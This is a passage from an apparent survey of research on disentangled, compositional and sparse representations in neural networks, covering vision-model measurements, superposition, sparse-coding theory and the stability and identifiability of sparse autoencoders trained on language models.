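If both circles move 0.5 to the right, a classifier trained on any three pictures still classifies the fourth correctly, so the code is transferable. But it is not stable, because the boundary is tilted when the blue circle is missing from training and vertical when the red circle is. If the circles move by 1 instead, the boundary trained without the red circle passes through that circle, so transfer fails too.

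Exact right angles therefore come from the stability requirement, which Uselis and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. A network could generalise perfectly without exact right angles. The theorem also assumes that only the readout is retrained, whereas in practice the encoder learns from the same limited data.

### Measurements in vision models

Uselis and colleagues compared the theory with three families of vision models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO learns from pictures alone. They estimated the vector for each factor value by averaging the codes of all pictures with that value. They then measured how much of the variation in the codes a sum of these vectors explains, counting only the part of the code that the readouts use.

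The codes were only partly additive, as the sums had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Changes in different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 is a right angle), compared with 0.32 for an untrained network.

To test generalisation, the researchers trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three data sets, models with more additive codes were more accurate on the unseen combinations. This agrees with the theory, but better training or more data might improve both measures without one causing the other.

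### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance implies a well-organised network. They propose the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*. A network is fractured if it handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be separate interfere with each other. They call the opposite ideal a *unified factored representation*.

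Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture is drawn by a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Every neuron's activity can therefore be displayed as a picture too.

People had bred a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same connections, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two outputs look identical, but in the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output.

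In the bred network, changing a single weight can have a recognisable effect: one weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorts the picture without a recognisable pattern. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

The trained network might still have a factored code in rotated form. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because many of its neurons show fine patterns unrelated to the skull. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. These changes produced meaningful variations in the bred network but not in the trained one.

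The comparison has a weakness that matters for larger models. Gradient descent can fit a single picture without learning its symmetry, because two separately learned halves fit it just as well. The bred network, by contrast, descends from symmetric pictures that people had selected before any skull appeared. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would unify the two halves, but leave the question open.

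Shai and colleagues trained their transformers under very different conditions, on constantly changing combinations of the same five processes. The two studies also examine different things. A network may keep factors in separate subspaces at one layer and still compute them with redundant mechanisms.

Varied training data can change what a network learns. del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer to fill in missing words in descriptions of pictures. Some combinations of shape and colour never occurred in training. With eight colours, the model almost always named the wrong shape for these combinations, and more pictures of the same kind did not help. Increasing the number of colours to as many as 216 raised its accuracy by up to 89 percentage points, probably because memorising every pair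 of shape and colour became harder. The more varied data also made the code more regular, so that a given change in one factor shifted the code in a more consistent direction.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They point out that a correct answer does not prove that the mechanism has improved, since the network trained to draw a skull also produced the right image despite its poorly factored code. Occasional errors are also weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model with a single method for addition might apply it unreliably.

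### Disentangled codes that fail on new combinations

A disentangled code may not be enough for a network to generalise. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested whether networks with more disentangled codes are better at producing new combinations of familiar factors, and found that disentanglement was largely unrelated to this ability. Decoders that were given the true factors directly, without an encoder, also failed to generalise, so imperfect disentanglement cannot be the only cause of the failure.

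Recognising new combinations is also difficult. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers on codes from several disentangling methods and tested them on unseen pairs of shape and size. Their accuracy was often no better than chance. The same classifiers did well on new pictures of familiar pairs, so the new combinations caused the problem.

Networks handle some new combinations of factors better than others. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) examines networks that represent each object separately. These networks could handle some new pairings, such as familiar shapes in new colours, but struggled with familiar shapes at new rotations. A new colour leaves a heart's outline unchanged, but a new angle gives it edges and corners that the network may never have drawn. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial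 Generalization* (2026) also identifies interacting factors as the hard case.

The choice of test matters just as much. Suppose pictures vary in shape, size and colour, and a network has learned a separate unit for every pair of shape and size. This entangled code will pass a test on new combinations of the three if every pair of shape and size occurred in training. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, therefore varied how many factor values a test picture may share with the closest training picture. They trained more than 5,000 vision models with the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy generally fell with fewer shared values, and no model could handle entirely new factor values.

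Camposampiero and colleagues also designed networks that process each factor separately but share most of their parameters. These were 23% more accurate than ordinary networks and needed 16% more parameters, whereas completely separate networks needed 600% more.

### Making the decoder keep the factors apart

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, traced the failure through the layers of a decoder. Their networks receive a horizontal position x and a vertical position y in separate units and must draw a blurred dot there. The training pictures leave out dots positioned in a central square, so every value of x and every value of y still occurs, but many pairs do not.

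When asked for a dot in the missing region, the networks usually drew several dots. They appeared to combine memorised pictures that had the right x with others that had the right y. Measurements in each layer showed that x and y were separate at the input but became increasingly mixed towards the output.

The brightness of the picture at a point (u, v) explains why the task is harder than it looks:

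exp(−(u − x)²/2σ²) × exp(−(v − y)²/2σ²)

The dot is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y, with σ setting their width, so a decoder that only adds contributions from x and y cannot draw it. Adding the stripes gives a cross. A later layer can turn the cross into a dot by keeping only the point where the stripes overlap, which works for any pair of positions. But a decoder that has memorised the training dots can reproduce them without learning this step.

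One remedy from Liang and colleagues gives every value of x and every value of y its own filter, an adjustable picture the same size as the output. Training applies two penalties to complicated filters. The first favours filters of low *rank*, which can be built from a few row and column patterns. A dot also has rank one, so this penalty alone still lets the network memorise dots. The second discourages variation within the row and column patterns, which favours stripes. Using both penalties gave the best results in the missing region, while the network without penalties was best on positions seen in training and worst on new ones.

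The other remedy is to change the training data. Liang and colleagues trained an ordinary decoder on pictures of single stripes, with and without some dots. When trained on stripes alone, it drew crosses at new positions. When the training data also included a modest number of dots, it drew dots at positions where it had seen none. For pictures N pixels wide, the number of training pictures needed grew in proportion to N, compared with about N³ when training on dots alone.

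Both remedies make the network represent each factor in the space of pixels, where the factors have to be combined. They rely on knowing the factors and having a simple picture for each one. A stripe can show horizontal position alone, but it is less obvious what picture would show only the age of a face. Liang and colleagues tested the approach only on this simple task and do not claim that it will work everywhere.

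### Single units or whole subspaces

The transformers above kept factors in subspaces that involve many units. Other networks, and some areas of the brain, have units that each respond to a single factor. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation based on two properties of real neurons: their firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy.

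Suppose that independent factors e₁, e₂ and so on all have mean 0 and the same variance, and that each ranges from −a to a. The activity of neuron j is a weighted sum plus a constant:

zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ

The average energy E[zⱼ²] is the variance of the neuron plus bⱼ². Whittington and colleagues hold the total variance of all neurons fixed, so that the code can't save energy by going silent. Only the constants then affect the total. To keep the activity from becoming negative, each constant must be at least

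bⱼ = a Σₖ |Mⱼₖ|

because independent factors will sometimes all take their worst values together. The square of this sum is always at least a² Σₖ Mⱼₖ², and the two are equal only if the neuron has at most one nonzero weight. The code with the lowest energy therefore has no neuron that mixes factors.

For example, if a = 1, two neurons that respond to 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ each need a constant of 1.4 to keep their activity from going negative, which adds 2 × 1.4² = 3.92 to the energy. Two neurons that respond to e₁ and e₂ separately have the same variance but need constants of only 1, which add 2. If negative activity were allowed, neither pair would need constants, and every rotation of the code would use the same energy.

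Another theorem covers networks that receive only linear mixtures of the factors. If the factors affect the data equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, then in the nonnegative code that uses the least energy while reproducing the data exactly with readout weights of limited size, each neuron again codes for a single factor. In experiments with simple networks, removing any one of the constraints led to neurons that mixed factors. Nonnegative activity also improved the MIG of a β-VAE on 3D Shapes. With nonlinear data, only the later layers of deep networks separated the factors.

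The theorem guarantees a modular code but not a compact one, since several neurons may encode the same factor. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If two factors never reach their extreme values together, a neuron that mixes them may need a smaller constant, so mixing can take less energy. Whittington and colleagues use this to explain why some brain cells that represent location respond only to location in some experiments, while rewards distort their responses in others.

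Transformers have both kinds of layer. The residual stream, where Shai and colleagues and Zhang and Marin-Llobet found their subspaces, can take negative values and has no preferred axes, so this argument gives no reason to expect single units to encode single factors there. The argument is more relevant to hidden layers whose activity cannot be negative, but its energy calculation assumes enough neurons for all the factors, and a language model may have far more factors than neurons.

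## Separating more causes than a network has dimensions

Two microphones are generally not enough to separate three voices. A layer of a language model may pose the same problem on a much larger scale, because its activity is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and text has far more topics, names and grammatical patterns than that. The problem can be solved if only a few of the possible causes are active at a time.

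### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study networks that represent each property of the input by a direction in the space of their activity. They call such properties *features*, a word that researchers also use for the directions that a method learns. If feature i has strength zᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activity is

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

This is the linear mixing model again, with the directions as the columns of the mixing matrix. *Superposition* means that there are more features than dimensions. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

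Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

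Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring the activity along each direction gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. These false readings are called *interference*. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the active feature. This filter can fail when two or more features are active at once, but that is rare when features are sparse. If five independent features are each active 10% of the time, two or more are active together 8% of the time, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

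Superposition would explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, because there would be too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in small networks and did not settle how far their results apply to large ones.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three causes and two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

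a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the data unchanged. Any two explanations of the same data differ by such a shift. Choosing between them requires an assumption of sparsity, as ICA required an assumption of independence.

| True strengths | Data | Sparsest code, signs allowed | Nonnegative code with the smallest sum |
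|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | Three codes tie | (2, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active cause can be recovered either way. When the first two causes are equally active, their sum is −a₃, so the sparsest signed code wrongly contains only the third cause, with a minus sign. With strengths of 2 and 1, the correct code (2, 1, 0) and the alternatives (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all have two nonzero entries. Choosing the code with the smallest sum of absolute values gives (1, 0, −1), which is also wrong.

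Requiring nonnegative strengths solves both cases, and it works whenever at least one cause is inactive. Lowering all three strengths equally would make the inactive one negative, and raising them equally would increase their sum. If all three causes are equally active, they cancel out. Strengths of (3, 2, 1) produce the same data as (2, 1, 0), so the amount common to all three is also lost when their strengths differ.

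A general theorem covers the signed case. The *spark* of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. As *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, a code with fewer nonzero entries than half the spark is the unique sparsest code for its input. The spark of the triangle is 3, so the guarantee covers only one active cause. For directions in general position in n dimensions, the spark is n + 1. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) notes that up to n/2 active causes are uniquely determined in this case, however many directions there are.

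These results assume that the directions are known. If the directions are unknown but only one cause is active at a time, the data lie on three rays, and a plot shows the directions. If two causes are active in every observation, the points fill the plane. Any three directions that surround the origin can then describe every point with two nonnegative numbers, so counting active causes is no longer enough to find the true directions.

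### From photographs to language models

In 1996, Olshausen and Field applied *sparse coding* to small patches of natural photographs. They described each patch as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned set, the *dictionary*. The learned patterns were Gabor functions, which are short stripes with a particular position and angle that fade out at the edges. Neuroscientists have since used sparse coding as a model of how the brain processes sensory input.

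Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the 256 pixel values of each image patch with 128 random mixtures of them and learned a dictionary from the mixtures. The dictionary looked like noise, but Gabor patterns reappeared when they compared the learned strengths of its elements with the original patches, so the sparse code had survived the compression.

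Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every patch, which takes too long for the millions or billions of activity lists that researchers collect from a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns an encoder that computes the strengths in one step:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activity of one layer while the model processes one token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes the training objective as the average over all tokens of

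‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

to be minimised with nonnegative strengths and with every column of the dictionary W at length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second favours codes with few and small strengths. Without the fixed length, training could evade the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The penalty distorts the strengths. For a single feature of true strength a, the objective (z − a)² + 2λz is smallest at z = a − λ, so the code understates the strength by λ and misses features weaker than λ. The popular *TopK* design avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

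### What unique recovery requires

Hillar and Sommer proved that data can determine both the directions and the strengths, up to order and scale, which is also the permitted ambiguity of linear ICA. The main condition is that no two codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same data:

if Az = Az′, then z = z′

The data must also include enough examples of different combinations of features. If the features' strengths are random, k + 1 observations of every possible set of k active features are enough. For 100 features with three active at a time, that is 4 × 161,700 = 646,800 observations. For 4,096 features with 40 active, a typical size for a small sparse autoencoder, that is about 10⁹⁸ observations.

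This number of observations is only a sufficient one, so fewer may be enough in practice. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that some or all of the directions can be recovered from noisy data even if far fewer combinations occur, the condition on A fails, or the assumed dictionary is too large.

The theorems concern the sparsest codes that reproduce the data, exactly or up to a small error. Training a sparse autoencoder may not find those codes, because the objective has many local optima. The reconstruction is also usually imperfect. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether all its activity is a sparse sum of fixed directions.

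### Different features from different runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the result depends on the random starting weights. They trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and paired up the features of two runs. A feature counted as shared if the encoder weights and the dictionary directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (This allows an angle of up to 46°.)

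For Pythia-160M, a small language model, two runs with 32,768 features shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one run. Many of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that people can interpret.

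Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, which is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures because the model, dictionary size and matching rule differ. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it was still about 8% after ten billion tokens.

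Removing many of the unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, whereas removing far fewer stable ones did clear damage. Unstable features were also rarer, and more of them responded to word fragments or punctuation.

The penalty in Dorrell's objective gives more consistent results than TopK. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of its features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activity, compared with 89% for TopK. Runs can also agree misleadingly because they started from the same weights, which is how *Aligned Training* (2026) explains the apparent stability of one modified design.

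Stability tests can detect failures even when features have plausible descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, an automatic system could still describe many features well, but few of the features reappeared in other runs. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting stability along with reconstruction error.

### A diagnosis and a partial remedy

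*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) traces the disagreement to three properties of the usual design. One is that strengths cannot be negative, so a feature that can push the activity either way needs two opposite directions. This uses up half the dictionary, and recovery theorems generally exclude opposite directions.

Another is that training does nothing to keep directions apart when they occur together. If four directions lie in one plane, every point in that plane is a combination of the first two and also of the last two. Two runs could then learn identical dictionaries and still report different active features. To rule this out, recovery theorems use the *restricted isometry property*, which requires that the dictionary D nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code:

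(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In the triangle, this condition holds with δ = ½ for codes with two nonzero entries. It fails for codes with three, because the code (1, 1, 1) has length √3 but produces zero. Checking every combination of 4,096 features is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues apply the condition only to combinations that occur in the data and add a penalty for violating it.

The remaining problem is that the encoder is too simple. When the point (x₁, x₂) lies between a₁ and a₂ in the triangle, the correct strength of the first cause is x₁ + x₂/√3, but when it lies between a₁ and a₃, the correct strength is x₁ − x₂/√3. A single weighted sum followed by ReLU cannot equal both. Nelson and colleagues therefore used an encoder that updates its output over five steps.

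They proved that two autoencoders with low reconstruction error nearly agree if both satisfy the relaxed length condition and the active features vary enough; in particular, no two features can always occur together. While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that an original assumption was too weak and replaced it.

The table gives the average agreement between pairs of runs. Agreement on directions is the cosine similarity after matching, and agreement on active features is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

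| Design | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| And the length penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| And five encoder steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The complete remedy worked almost perfectly on artificial data. On Pythia it gave the best reconstruction, but agreement between runs was slightly lower than with plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Allowing negative strengths helped most on Pythia. On DINOv2, an image model, the length penalty gave the best agreement on active features, 0.59 against 0.52 for TopK.

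The artificial data favoured allowing negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues generated the data from 4,096 directions with strengths of both signs, so a nonnegative autoencoder would have needed twice as many features to represent them. If real causes only ever add to the activity, allowing negative strengths can produce the errors seen with the triangle.

### Features that a sparse dictionary misrepresents

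If two causes always occur together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them from the data alone. Even when they sometimes occur apart, a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features favours merging them, because two perpendicular features of strength 1 add 2 to the total, while a single feature in the direction of their sum adds only √2, or about 1.41. A small dictionary may therefore have one feature for a tree beside a pavement and none for either alone.

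Favoring fewer active features also affects categories within categories. Every labrador is a dog, so the natural code for a labrador has two active features, one for dogs and one for labradors. A single feature can combine both directions, and the dog feature then does not activate for labradors, an effect called *feature absorption*. In one reported case, a feature for words that start with S did not respond to "short", which had its own feature. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller dictionary. For example, one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for its digits, its letters and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

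Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary under his objective cannot contain a pair of features in which one is active only when the other is, unless both have the same direction. In an autoencoder for GPT-2, he found no such pair among 3,700 features on text like the training data, but pairs did appear when he applied the same autoencoder to French, German or computer code. Splitting is not evidence that a language model lacks broad categories, because the objective would remove features for them from the dictionary anyway. With unlimited features, splitting can continue until every direction in which data lie has its own feature.

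As Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) enlarged their autoencoders in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the feature for words that start with "a" first became harder to find and then easier again. This dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features per text as the largest. The result is compatible with Dorrell's theorem, because their autoencoders limit the number of active features instead of penalising the sum of their strengths. Using both "dog" and "labrador" therefore adds no penalty as long as the total stays within the limit.

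Some factors need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle in a plane. Three directions 120° apart can describe every hue with nonnegative strengths, and so can the same three directions rotated by any angle. If all hues are equally common, the objective has the same value at every angle, so different runs will arrive at different angles.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and another twenty shared a single plane. The eighty reappeared in nearly every run, while the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders partly recovered their shared plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned similar subspaces from run to run. This suggests that many runs find the same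 subspace but divide it differently, though Gerasimov and colleagues point out that the evidence does not prove this for every unstable feature.

### A test with four known concepts

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, so tests with known answers are also needed. Mueller and colleagues used their generated sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, to test autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

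Most features carried information about only one concept, so disentanglement was high. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Linear classifiers trained on the labels tracked the concepts much better than single features did, and Mueller and colleagues recommend them when the concepts to look for are already known. When concepts were correlated, the most reliable autoencoder was one trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, which fits the earlier argument that pairs can reveal separate factors.

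Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated most with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used classifiers on the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They defined *selectivity* as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25, where the side effects together were four times as large as the intended change, to 0.84. A few features were much more selective, scoring up to 1.29.

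When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Suppose one feature raises the score for past tense by 2 and for positive sentiment by 1, and another raises only sentiment, by 3. Changing both raises the tense score by 2 and the sentiment score by 4, but the first feature still cannot change tense without also changing sentiment.

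These selectivity scores call for some caution because the total in the denominator grows with the number of concepts tested, and setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may put the model in a state that never occurs with real text. Other researchers have also found that the features that best detect a concept are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Even so, a high disentanglement score did not guarantee that anyone could change one concept without changing others.

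### Whether the description has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude from the differences between runs that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. There could be many useful ways to divide up a network's activity, as there are with a map. A feature that reliably detects legal citations can help someone search a model's activity for them, even if another run doesn't find the same feature.

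Other uses require a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers hope to use such a list to verify, for example, that a model will never lie. They cannot do this with a list that omits a third of the features found in another run. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two autoencoders yield different mechanisms for the same behaviour, both cannot be right. This is true when the mechanisms predict different effects of changing the model's activity, but both descriptions can be accurate if they only use different axes in the same plane.

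Gerasimov and colleagues found a way to make dictionaries more stable. They pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary one.

Peng and colleagues argue that a unique set of features may exist after all. Suppose that M directions describe every text exactly, with at most K active at a time, and that the texts cover all combinations with enough variety. They proved that any other exact dictionary with fewer than M directions, if it meets the same condition on its directions, must use at least 2K features for some texts. Their theory also predicts that autoencoders find the most common features first, which would explain why the unstable features in GPT-2 were rarer.

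The theory was tested on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the overlap for principal component analysis never exceeded 15%. Such overlap between autoencoders is hard to explain if the features are arbitrary. But the matching rule accepted directions up to 46° apart, and about 30% of the directions in the smallest autoencoders did not have a match at every larger size, so the evidence for a unique set of features is strongest for common ones.
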